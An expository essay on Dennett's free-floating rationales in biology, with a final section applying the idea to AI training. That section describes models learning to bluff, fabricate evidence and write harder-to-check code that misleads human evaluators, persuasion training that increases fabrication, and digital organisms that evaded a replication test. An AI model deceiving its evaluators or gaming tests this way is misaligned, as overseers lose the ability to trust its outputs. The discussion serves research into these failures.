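# Dennett's free-floating rationales and AI behavior learned without intent

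## What Dennett means by a free-floating rationale

A free-floating rationale is a reason that explains why selection favored a design or behavior, although no agent represented that reason. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the term for a kind of explanation that biologists use constantly, in which they give a good reason for what an animal does without having to suppose that the animal has the reason in mind. "Selection" here covers any process that keeps or strengthens variants according to their effects. Dennett mostly meant natural selection, but in *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018), a summary of his 2017 book, he also put machine learning among the "Darwinesque" inventions that exceed our understanding. The concept is therefore relevant to AI systems, in which training can produce behavior that no engineer asked for.

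### The bird that feigns a broken wing

Dennett's first example was a deceptive behavior that biologists call a distraction display. Many ground-nesting birds, some of them only distantly related, flutter off as though one wing were broken when a predator approaches. The predator goes after what looks like an easy meal and leaves the helpless chicks behind. In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, Dennett (1983) asked what the bird would have to be thinking if it were a deceiver in the full sense, and wrote those thoughts as a soliloquy, a device he took from the biologist Richard Dawkins.

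New Savanna's *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) reproduces the passage at length. The imagined bird reflects that it nests low and cannot protect its chicks once a predator finds them, and that this predator soon will find them unless something distracts it. The predator would gladly eat the parent instead, but will give chase only if it believes it has a fair chance of a catch. Signs of a broken wing would give it that belief, so the bird decides to fake them. This reasoning requires the bird to have a view about what another animal believes and how to change that belief.

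Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. In his more realistic version, the bird notices a predator and feels a sudden urge to perform its display, without knowing why. He added that even crediting the bird with puzzlement was probably too generous. On what he called the "killjoy" interpretation, the display is a simple built-in reaction to a certain kind of stimulus. Field experiments on plovers have since examined how much more than that may be going on in the bird's mind, but the concept of a free-floating rationale does not depend on the results.

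If the killjoy is right, is the display still deception? Dennett answered "yes and no." The individual bird no longer gets credit for the idea, but the display still exists because it fools predators. Birds whose display drew predators away lost fewer chicks, and the surviving chicks inherited the tendency. Of all the facts about the birds' ancestry, this is the one that explains why they display on just these occasions. Even on the killjoy's reading, the display is functional deception, which means misleading a receiver in a way that persists because it misleads, whatever the sender has in mind.

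An observer may credit an individual creature with a rationale, then discover that the creature is too simple to hold it. Dennett advises the observer to ask whether the clever behavior could be a coincidence before discarding the rationale. If it could not, the observer should attribute the rationale to the evolving genotype, meaning the inherited makeup of the lineage as selection has altered it over the generations. Nothing in a genotype thinks about predators either. Dennett suggests that Mother Nature recognized the reason, but immediately corrects this to say that nobody did, including the bird and its ancestors.

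### What such a reason predicts

Moths are a clearer example, since nobody thinks a moth worked out the advantages of camouflage. Some moths and butterflies have eyespots on their wings, markings that resemble the eyes of a larger animal and can startle or mislead a bird. When Dennett says the deceptive rationale is "there", he means that it predicts, and so explains, what we will find within some range of cases. If bats were the only animals that hunted moths in some place, we should not expect the moths there to have eyespots, because a visual trick would not work on a hunter that barely uses its eyes. We make this prediction by asking what a sensible deceiver would do in the circumstances, without relying on any facts about what moths think.

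The same reasoning works for ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest. They respond to oleic acid, a chemical the corpses give off, and have no concept of death or hygiene. *Nature's Mind* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2005) suggests that if decaying ants gave off some other chemical, the behavior would have evolved as a response to that chemical instead. A commenter on the post thought the ants would more likely have ended up with a different strategy altogether.

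That is a fair complaint, and Dennett had already conceded the general point behind it. Replying to two critics in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) granted that selection can only filter. It will favor a suitable variant if one appears, but nothing ensures that one will. Snails exposed to a parasite that castrates them, for example, may evolve the best available response, but they may also die out and take the parasite with them, or the two may go on indefinitely in a half-stable arrangement. The moth prediction is therefore safer in the negative form Dennett gave it. Eyespots will be absent where only bats hunt as long as selection does not favor a useless marking and the marking does nothing else for the moth, such as attract a mate. Predicting that eyespots will be present wherever birds hunt also requires assuming that the right mutations have occurred.

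### The intentional stance and two senses of "why"

These predictions rely on the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. Dennett had been developing the idea since *Intentional Systems* (1971), and in 1983 he recommended it to ethologists, the biologists who study animal behavior. The abstract of *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* presents it as an interim way of describing what animals do, one that avoids the behaviorists' ban on mental terms without committing the researcher too early to a particular model of what happens inside the animal. His main example was the apparent communication of vervet monkeys.

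Taking the intentional stance toward something requires few assumptions about how it works inside. Dennett was willing to take it toward the part of a vending machine that detects counterfeit coins, although he granted that calling one of its rejections an "error" makes sense only in light of what the machine's users want from it. He was also willing to take it toward natural selection. Ringen, one of the critics he answered in 1993, held that biologists can explain adaptations without talking about what Mother Nature had in mind. Dennett replied that explaining a trait by what it is an adaptation for and explaining an action by the agent's beliefs and desires are the same kind of explanation at very different time scales. An engineer has foresight and evolution has none, but Dennett saw this too as only a difference of degree, because some engineers are dull creatures of habit who adopt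 a good design if it happens to occur to them. This is the boldest part of his account, but one can use the concept of a free-floating rationale without it, since the broken-wing display has its rationale whether or not we think of selection as a dull engineer.

In *The Evolution of Reasons*, Dennett (2014) distinguishes two questions that English speakers ask with the word "why." "How come?" asks for the process that produced something, and a full answer can leave out purposes. "What for?" asks for a purpose. On the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, there are circles of stones that look as if somebody had laid them out. Cycles of freezing and thawing are enough to explain them, and they have no purpose. The broken-wing display can also be explained by a process, involving nerves, muscles and a long history of births and deaths, but it has a purpose too, which is to lead predators away from the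 nest.

Dennett held that evolution begins with the first question and arrives at the second. The lifeless world had many causes but no purposes. It also had cycles, such as tides, seasons and repeating chemical reactions. In Rouse's account of the story, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, membranes shielded some of the chemical cycles from disruption, and some of the resulting things persisted or reproduced better than their rivals. There were then reasons why their parts had the shape and order they had. Rouse accepts that living things have goals but doubts that having goals gives them reasons. This is one of several doubts about whether such reasons explain anything.

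### Competence without comprehension

By the time of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett had a slogan for what the bird and the moth have in common, "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding why it works. His favorite example compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look surprisingly alike. In an interview that Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017) excerpts, Dennett describes the church as a top-down product, with a boss who thought it out in advance. The termites have no boss and no plan. In a passage that Prospect quotes, Dennett says that there are reasons for the shapes of both buildings, but only Gaudí *had* his reasons.

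Dennett's summary of the book adds a bacterium, with its millions of moving parts, and a cuckoo chick, which has no idea what it is doing. Humans are examples too. People find certain things disgusting, usually for good reasons that researchers are only now working out. Thomas Nagel rejected much of the book in his review for The New York Review of Books, but he found this part obviously true of creatures like us. We digest meals, reach for doorknobs and turn sound waves into sentences, and the reasons we do these things the way we do are mostly not *our* reasons.

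The slogan comes with a rule of method, which Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, quotes from the book: where competence alone would explain what we observe, we should not add comprehension. It resembles the nineteenth-century canon of the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who advised against crediting an animal with a higher faculty if a lower one would do. The rule is a default that evidence can overturn. In his reply, *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) called the absence of humanlike comprehension a null hypothesis and insisted that comprehension, where it exists, is partial and varies even among people. A rat can learn from a single bad experience to avoid a food by its smell, and there is a sound reason for such a design. The rat relies so heavily on the smell that an experimenter can easily trick it, even though it seems to have an updatable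 model of its world. Dennett described the mechanism as a simpler substitute for a more comprehending model.

The 2017 book borrows an account of what guided deception requires from the ethologist David McFarland, in a passage that MindBlog's *Termite castles, human minds, and Daniel Dennett* (2017) reproduces. An animal can get by with a set of competing controllers, each of which takes over when some condition, such as hunger, becomes pressing enough. Its goals are then only implicit in the feedback loops. But an animal that communicates will not last long if it openly displays its state to every competitor. It needs a private buffer in which it can represent its own state separately from its current task, and this buffer makes guided deception possible. Bluffing in a fight is common among animals and can be entirely stereotyped, but on this view versatile deception requires the private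 buffer.

### In what sense the reasons exist

Dennett calls a rationale "free-floating" because no mind holds it, at least until a biologist works it out, and even then the biologist represents it, not the bird. Some readers have wrongly suspected that he believed in ghostly reasons that existed before there were minds. In a 2014 passage that New Savanna also quotes, he compared these reasons with numbers and centers of gravity. The planets had a number before anybody could count them, and asteroids had centers of gravity before there were physicists to calculate them.

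An asteroid's center of gravity is a fact about how its mass is distributed. Knowing it helps to predict how the asteroid will move, but a geologist who drilled for it would find only rock. Likewise, dissecting the bird would not reveal the rationale of the broken-wing display, which concerns a pattern involving the parent, the chicks, the predator and the history of their encounters. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because there is no formula for deriving a rationale from the history of a species. Anyone who knows where an asteroid's mass lies can compute its center of gravity, the average position of the mass, and will get the same answer as everyone else. William Benzon, who wrote the New Savanna post, accepts nearly everything Dennett says about the bird but still calls the term "free-floating rationale" a useless reification.

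The term dates from Dennett's paper in the September 1983 issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He reprinted the paper in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and Philosophy, et cetera quotes the crucial passage from there. Dennett's own list of the places where he had used the term starts with 1983, so accounts that date it to 1995, the year of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, are wrong. The 2014 chapter contains the comparison with numbers and the two senses of "why". The 2017 book made free-floating rationales, together with competence without comprehension, central to a history of minds.

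### A kite, a moth and a poker player

A child flies a kite over a field, and a prairie dog dives into its hole at the shadow. Rouse takes the case from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who regards the dive as a mistaken identification of a predator. If he is right, the kite has misled the prairie dog, but this is a mere by-product. Nobody makes or flies kites because they frighten prairie dogs, so the effect has a cause and no reason behind it. (The dive is another matter. Diving at shadows has kept prairie dogs away from real predators.)

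Moths have eyespots because the markings mislead birds. Without the birds, selection would stop maintaining the markings. No moth or bird represents any of this, so the rationale is free-floating and the deception is functional.

A poker player with a weak hand raises the bet because she expects her opponent to infer a strong one and fold. She has a represented reason, which is a reason that an agent holds in a form that helps cause what the agent does. If she learned that her opponent had seen her cards, she would drop the bluff at once, whereas a lineage of moths whose bird predators disappeared would need many generations to lose its spots. Her bluff is strategic deception, meaning that she misleads because she represents that doing so will serve her goal. The two kinds of deception can occur together. A player who has bluffed profitably for years may bluff partly from calculation and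 partly from a habit that her winnings have strengthened, and the habit could have a rationale that she has never thought about.

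## Whether a reason that nobody has explains anything

Dennett did not lay out his case for free-floating rationales formally. In the 1983 passage that New Savanna reproduces, it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The behavior is no coincidence. Birds feign a broken wing on just the occasions when doing so could save their chicks.
2. Selection favored the behavior because of one of its effects, which is that it fools predators.
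3. Citing such an effect supports predictions (that moths will lack eyespots where only bats hunt them, for example), so it explains.
4. The reason is therefore real, although nobody represents it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises in the case of the bird, though they are easier to doubt when a trait's purpose is less obvious. Most philosophers who object to the argument dispute the third premise or the use of the word "reason" in the conclusion.

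### Does the rationale add anything to the pattern?

Benzon (2015), in *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"*, argues that free-floating rationales are redundant. Birds flutter, predators follow them and chicks survive. Once a biologist has spotted this pattern, adding a rationale makes nothing more predictable. Dennett had praised Dawkins for repeatedly translating his talk of selfishness into plain terms in *The Selfish Gene*. Benzon thinks rationales need no such translation because the ordinary adaptive account already provides it.

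He also distinguishes prediction from explanation, which the third premise conflates. Astronomers could predict the motions of the planets mathematically before Newton derived the mathematics from physical principles. Similarly, an observer may predict that a mother bird will act wounded when a predator comes too close, but be unable to explain why. An explanation must include the advantages and disadvantages of the animals' possible actions, and some assurance that known mechanisms could have produced the behavior.

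Benzon argues that imagining the bird's soliloquy is useful because our brains evolved machinery for dealing with other people, which we also put to other uses. Irving Geis, an artist who drew complex biomolecules, studied a molecule by imagining a walk through it, an exercise he had learned as an architecture student. The exercise helped him, but that was not evidence that molecules are buildings. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby found that a logic problem that many people get wrong becomes manageable when it concerns relationships between people. So a biologist may think better about an animal's behavior by imagining that the animal is scheming, even when it isn't.

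Dennett answered the charge of redundancy in a 1990 passage that the philosopher Ruth Millikan quotes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. He granted that we can describe every process of natural selection without intentional language, but said that doing so would make our descriptions much clumsier and less general, and fill them with unwanted detail. We would also miss the pattern that lets us make predictions and say what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, many distantly related species perform the broken-wing display, and a complete record of births and deaths in each species would not show what the records had in common. To state the common pattern, we have to mention what the display is good for.

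Once Benzon's pattern includes what the display is good for, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it. He is right that a rationale is not an additional cause alongside the births and deaths. He is also right about the third premise. Successful predictions are evidence that a biologist has found the effect that selection favored, but the history in the second premise provides the explanation.

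Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, accepts free-floating rationales but rejects the idea of Mother Nature as an agent with beliefs. Suppose we credit Mother Nature with the belief that good eyesight aids survival. A belief ought to be capable of being false, and this one could be false only if the keen-eyed members of the population kept dying by accident, such as by being struck by lightning. That can happen to a few animals, but over many generations and large numbers it is so unlikely that we would look for a hidden defect that attracts lightning. We therefore never have to explain a trait by saying that Mother Nature wrongly thought it was the better one, and the facts about eyesight explain everything that her beliefs were supposed to explain.

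Von Bülow thinks that even treating natural selection as a well-designed machine assumes too much. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the missing handle, but we can't infer one part of natural selection from another in this way. He proposes a more modest "selection stance", in which we regard a process as persistently selecting for some quality and for whatever promotes it. The rationale of the broken-wing display is then a chain of facts about what is good for what, and these facts hold whether or not anybody appreciates them. One of them is that looking like easy prey helps a bird lure a predator away.

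Von Bülow concedes that we may need the intentional stance to find the links, because one of them concerns what the predator takes the bird to be. But we take that stance toward the animals, and selection needs no mind, not even a metaphorical one. He calls his arguments persuasive rather than compelling.

### Ringen and Bennett on independence

In commentaries from 1993, Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett attacked Dennett from opposite sides. By Dennett's account, Ringen thought we could say what a trait was selected *for* without mentioning purposes, and made him choose between the neo-Darwinians, who reduce purpose to a mechanism or eliminate it, and the Aristotelian view that purposes are real and irreducible. Bennett objected that we can establish what an animal believes and wants without knowing anything about its evolution. Dennett remarked that if both were right, we could have a theory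 of evolution without intentions and a theory of intentions without evolution.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) points out that people explained behavior by thoughts and wants for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. He proposes a "unity condition": we may credit an animal with a goal only if the goal unifies behavior that nothing simpler unifies. If an animal waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, the stimulus and response are enough to explain the behavior. But some animals run, swim, climb or kill, depending on the smells and sounds around them. The only thing these episodes have in common is that they usually end in food, so we can say that these animals want food.

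The condition also helps to identify mistakes. Suppose an animal that snaps at flies sometimes catches a bit of windblown bark. It may mistake the bark for a fly, or it may correctly think that it is catching something small and dark. To decide, Dennett would ask why selection favored the snapping, while Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies, and the bark was a mistake.

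Dennett replied to both critics that they had underestimated how idealized their explanations were. A perfect reason-tracking system would respond appropriately to any new situation, and would do so because the response was appropriate. No such system exists, "human or otherwise". There are only better and worse approximations to one, as with a frictionless bearing. For Dennett, having a reason is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on how flexibly a system responds to the considerations for and against what it does, and he saw no principled point at which real reasons begin. He added that what one theorist calls a unifying concept, another will call an inflated name for a list of tropisms, meaning fixed responses to stimuli.

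This is a good reply to anyone who wants a sharp line. It is less effective against Bennett, who also thinks that the justification for speaking of beliefs comes in degrees, but adds that for some things, such as thermostats, there is none. Bennett's independence claim also helps the concept of a free-floating rationale. We could hardly say that the display has a reason that the bird does not have if the only way to find out what the bird wanted was to ask what selection had favored.

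Bennett gives evolution another role, which is to help justify predictions about an animal's behavior. Even if an animal has always done what gets it food, we need a reason to expect it to dig when its next meal requires digging. One possible reason is that it inherited many mechanisms that survived among its ancestors because they got food. The other is that it learns from results. Either reason makes the pattern "more than a coincidence" and entitles us to expect it to continue. Dennett accepted this and said he could not yet see how it differed from his own view.

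### Explaining the population and explaining the bird

Even a correct rationale can be offered as the answer to the wrong question. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, discusses the phylogeny fallacy, an error that Lickliter and Berry named in 1990. It is the mistake of using an explanation of why a population has a trait as if it explained what happens in the individual. Biologists often draw this contrast in Ernst Mayr's terms. Ultimate causes explain why organisms have the adaptations they have, while proximate causes explain how an organism's parts produce what it does. To commit the fallacy is to give an ultimate answer to a proximate question. Zing Yang Kuo made a similar complaint in 1921, when he wrote that to call a behavior an instinct is merely to confess our ignorance of how it developed.

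"Plovers feign injury because it lures predators away" is not fallacious as an answer to an ultimate question, which asks why a behavior evolved. The prediction about moths and bats is not fallacious either, since it is about what we will find in a population.

"This plover is feigning injury because it lures predators away" is ambiguous. It may be harmless shorthand for saying that the plover inherited a mechanism that spread because it lured predators away, and that something has just triggered it. But a speaker who means that the prospect of luring the fox away moved this plover commits the fallacy, unless there is separate evidence that the plover represents that prospect. The rationale leaves open the possibility that the sight of the fox and the state of the bird's nervous system were enough to cause the behavior.

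The mistake matters most when somebody uses the rationale to predict what the individual will do next. A bird that feigned injury in order to lure the fox would stop once the fox had seen through the trick, and might try something else, whereas a bird with a simple built-in reaction would keep fluttering. We can predict from the history of the species that plovers will have some behavior that works in the usual conditions, but we can't tell from it which of these two birds we are watching.

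Dennett's own use of the concept avoids this error because he took the rationale away from the individual before assigning it to the genotype. But "assigning it to the genotype" invites another error, which is to treat a gene or an innate program as an account of how a behavior develops. Rama and the biologists he draws on object to this. Knowing that selection favored the display, or even which genes matter to it, does not explain how the display develops in a young bird.

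### Purposes invented in hindsight

Dennett conceded in 1993 that because selection guarantees nothing, we have "only the rationales of hindsight". But in hindsight, a clever person can invent a plausible purpose for almost any trait. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such explanations "Just So Stories". Richard Francis later coined the term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every outcome of evolution, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith adopted it.

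Dennett responded in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a set of reviews by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. He wrote that he had expected the book to present many biologists misled by talk of agents, but had found none. He noted that biologists confidently propose gene transfers that took place billions of years ago, and nobody accuses them of telling Just So Stories. In his view, critics demand an unattainable standard of evidence almost exclusively from hypotheses about human evolution. He admitted that some people defend a hypothesis on its plausibility alone, sometimes egregiously. He said that much of the progress in evolutionary biology consists of confirming or refuting bold guesses that began as Just So Stories.

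Confirming a free-floating rationale first requires evidence of heritable variation. Birds must differ in how they display, or must have differed in the past, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. Otherwise, selection cannot act on the display. Godfrey-Smith adds that differences in reproduction must depend on what the individuals are like. To the extent that they depend on luck, the result is drift, meaning random change in a population, and a trait that spread by drift has no rationale.

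The next requirement is a measured advantage. Parents that display should lose fewer chicks than similar parents that do not, and this should be because predators follow the parents. Without checking the cause, a researcher might credit the display for a difference that came from better-hidden nests.

The most telling evidence is the loss of the trait where its advantage is absent. Von Bülow imagines a population living in dark caves, where the resources that eyes require are better used for something else and selection favors rudimentary eyes or none. The corresponding test for the broken-wing display would be a population that has long lived without ground predators. The display should fade there. It may fade slowly if it does the birds little harm, so finding it a few generations after the predators disappeared would prove nothing.

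Seeing whether a trait is lost when conditions change can also help distinguish between its possible purposes. Good eyesight may have spread because it helped animals avoid predators, and may persist because it helps them choose mates. We can't tell from a present advantage which purpose came first, but if a population lost its predators and kept its good eyesight, that would be evidence that avoiding predators is not what maintains it now.

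### Functions without an interpreter

Millikan accepts that natural purposes are real even though nobody represents them, but she disagrees with Dennett about what makes them real. By her account, Dennett treats the intentional stance as basic, so that we interpret nature's purposes much as we interpret a person's, always with some freedom. Millikan instead bases function on selection history, so a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its kind did that caused selection to favor them. This would be true even if nobody had ever interpreted anything.

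Her argument starts from a puzzle about the intentional stance. If the visible corner of a sheet of paper had ink marks resembling the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we would expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of Stockholm only if we thought somebody had made it as a map. Likewise, a few intelligent-looking actions are a tiny part of what a rational creature would do, and we have no reason to expect more of the same unless something shaped the creature to behave that way. Natural selection did the shaping, directly or through the ability to learn. So the intentional stance depends on facts about design, and we can investigate those facts without pretending that nature has beliefs.

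Millikan accepts that some functions are imprecise. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly, it may be impossible to say whether the behavior is for catching flies, food or certain proteins. But these uncertainties are limited to particular cases, and she insists that poor evidence about a history does not make the history indeterminate.

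Rama includes her among the theorists who commit the phylogeny fallacy, because she uses the history of a kind of trait to say what an individual's trait is supposed to do. A defender could answer that saying what a heart is for is different from saying how it grew. Even if the objection succeeds, it applies to norms for the individual, not to the claim that a population has a trait because of what the trait did.

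On both Dennett's view and Millikan's, the broken-wing display exists because it fools predators, no bird has to represent that reason, and evidence can show that a proposed purpose is wrong. Both views also leave open whether a particular bird does represent the reason. They differ when two purposes fit everything anyone could observe about a trait. For Millikan, one of them may still be the right one because of the trait's history, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett, as she reads him, would say there is no further fact to find.

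## How training can produce behavior whose reason nobody had in mind

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces several answers to a question, and each answer gets a score from a person, an automatic test, or a second model that imitates people's judgments. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

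This procedure reinforces high-scoring answers regardless of why they scored well. When a scorer misses an error, training reinforces both the error and whatever made it hard to notice.

### A model that bluffs

In this invented and greatly simplified example, a model faces tasks it cannot solve. Each time, it either admits this or bluffs, which here just means giving a confident wrong answer. Human raters approve 40% of the admissions, which are honest but not much help, and 60% of the bluffs, because many of them look right. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of bluffing by 60/40, or 1.5. If the model starts by bluffing 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9. Ten rounds multiply them by about 58, raising them to 6.4 to 1, so the model now bluffs about 86% of the time.

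Nobody wanted the model to bluff. The developers wanted correct answers and used approval as a guide to correctness, while the raters approved what they believed was correct. Training also reinforces bluffing whether or not the model represents anything about raters. Yet bluffing became common for a reason, which is that it wins approval from people who can't detect it.

Now suppose the raters get better tools and approve only 20% of bluffs. Each round of training then halves the odds of bluffing, and after ten more rounds the model bluffs less than 1% of the time. This is the moth and bat test applied to training. A trick should disappear once it can no longer fool its audience. But the checking has to be good enough. If the better tools had cut approval of bluffs only to 45%, raters would still have approved bluffs more often than admissions of failure, and bluffing would have kept spreading,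 only more slowly.

Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the incentive is realistic. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard training and evaluation reward confident guessing over admitting ignorance. This makes guessing the best policy even for a model that has no basis for an answer, according to the summary of their argument in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026).

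### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Researchers who evolve computer programs have run into the same problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from the field, including one about an experiment by Charles Ofria. Ofria kept a population of self-copying programs, or digital organisms, which mutated as they replicated. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. He wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

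Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed the test, then replicated quickly once back in the population. He changed the test inputs to match the variety of the normal environment, but this only partly solved the problem. An organism that randomly performed the speed-boosting tasks half the time, for instance, had a 50% chance of passing, after which it could replicate faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

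Lehman and his coauthors compare the organisms to animals that play dead in front of a predator. This is an especially clear case of a free-floating rationale, because Ofria was trying to prevent this outcome and the organisms were short programs with no concept of a test. There is also good evidence for the rationale, since the behavior that got past the test changed when Ofria changed the test.

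### Models that mislead their evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgments. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose one of two answers to each question and argued for it, and a reward model trained on human judgments scored the result. The researchers rewarded the second model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with a few simple tests of their own.

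The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. Training had raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but had barely improved correctness. Wrong outputs had become more convincing. The judges now accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

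Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but people found the later version's more convincing. The earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later version in one case made up statistics that persuaded the person judging it. The later programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test a student wrote for it but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test a student tried.

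To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only answers and programs that were correct. Correctness improved this time, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The question-answering model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and people tended to mark them "unsure". We should expect this result if the misleading arguments had spread because they won approval. Since nobody can rerun the plover's evolution without foxes, this is better evidence for a free-floating rationale than most biologists can get.

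Wen's group call the behavior "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. Their experiment does not show whether the model represented anything about the people it misled.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the evaluators with customers, voters and social media users, all simulated by a language model. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and posts about news stories, under instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. One training method trained the model to write more like the winning message. The other also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

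Harmful behavior increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior that they measured. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose by 188.6%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. The one exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same method. The gains in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original ones in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

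In one case, the audience's preference probably doesn't explain the falsehoods. Under the simpler training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the pitches won only 50.08% of their contests with the original model's. A falsehood that wins no extra customers may be a by-product, just as the prairie dog's fright is a by-product of the kite. Similarly, a post by Qwen or Llama gave a death toll of 80 where the news article had at least 78, and it's hard to see how the change helped the post.

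Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined this link between falsehood and reward in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and argued from a fixed list of evidence to another model playing a juror. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, the prosecutors went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six.

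The researchers then measured which of 42 persuasive strategies went with larger shifts in the juror's belief, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. False information, misrepresentation and coercive language were among the most effective, and training had also amplified them most. Some honest strategies, such as appeals to logic, worked well too. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest success, so training could favor whichever strategies were easiest to discover. These results are correlations, but they provide evidence that fabrication was rewarded, which El and Zou's figures do not.

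This effect does not appear in every experiment. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in the models' behavior, though 50 steps may have been too few. Fine-tuning for honesty made the models lie less often.

Naboulsi's study shows how easy it would be to blame the reward for fabrication without enough evidence. He asked 900 questions of open models at various stages of training and found that training after the initial text-prediction stage raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. A scorer that counted citations without checking them would have given the later models' answers higher scores. But before collecting any data, he had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may instead have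 learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite sources. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward causes the fabrication would require changing the reward during training, as Wen's group did.

### What Dennett said about AI

Dennett's warnings about AI mostly concerned other dangers. In *The Singularity* (2015), he dismissed the fear that superintelligent machines would take over and worried instead about "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, reports that he expected computers to become more competent but doubted that they would soon comprehend much, because they lacked the autonomy and social practices that fostered comprehension in people.

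Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, called the AI of the time "parasitic on human intelligence". He said it extracted patterns from whatever people had produced, including some of their worst habits, but was not an agent because it could not be "moved by reasons", a phrase he took from Kant. He thought it important to keep AI that way. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that language models already respond to reasons to some extent, since no fixed procedure could handle demanding conversations without keeping track of what users want. It then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own. The question is fair, but a system could track a user's reasons very well without having any of its own.

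*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarizes a talk in which Dennett argued that agents of almost any kind have reasons to deceive, to withhold information and to secure their own autonomy, and that this makes AI agents hard to control. He therefore proposed that AI systems generate candidate solutions and that humans evaluate them and choose. This may be good advice for using a finished system, but if developers train the system on people's choices, they recreate the conditions of Wen's experiment, in which people can choose a candidate because it looks right, even if it is wrong. Dennett saw part of this difficulty, since he also wanted the evaluators to understand the system's limitations well enough not to defer to it.

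Dennett's best-known remark about evolution and AI comes from a 2023 article in The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He warned against "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human, and said that unlike nuclear bombs, "these weapons can reproduce." He added that evolution is not restricted to living organisms. He was describing how AI systems spread through society as people copy and share them, not how they are trained. Selection of that kind could favor a manipulative chatbot over its rivals even if nobody ever updated its weights.

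Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues explicitly applied the idea to training in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022). They used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simple simulated world, and described finding the "free-floating rationale" behind the agents' behavior. In one scenario, an agent needs a knife to eat a chicken, but another animal will eat the chicken first if it sees the agent pick up the knife. The agent learns to get rid of the animal beforehand, and the researchers compare it to a cuckoo chick, which disposes of its nestmates. They note that an agent may be unaware of the rationale for behavior it learned instead of planned.

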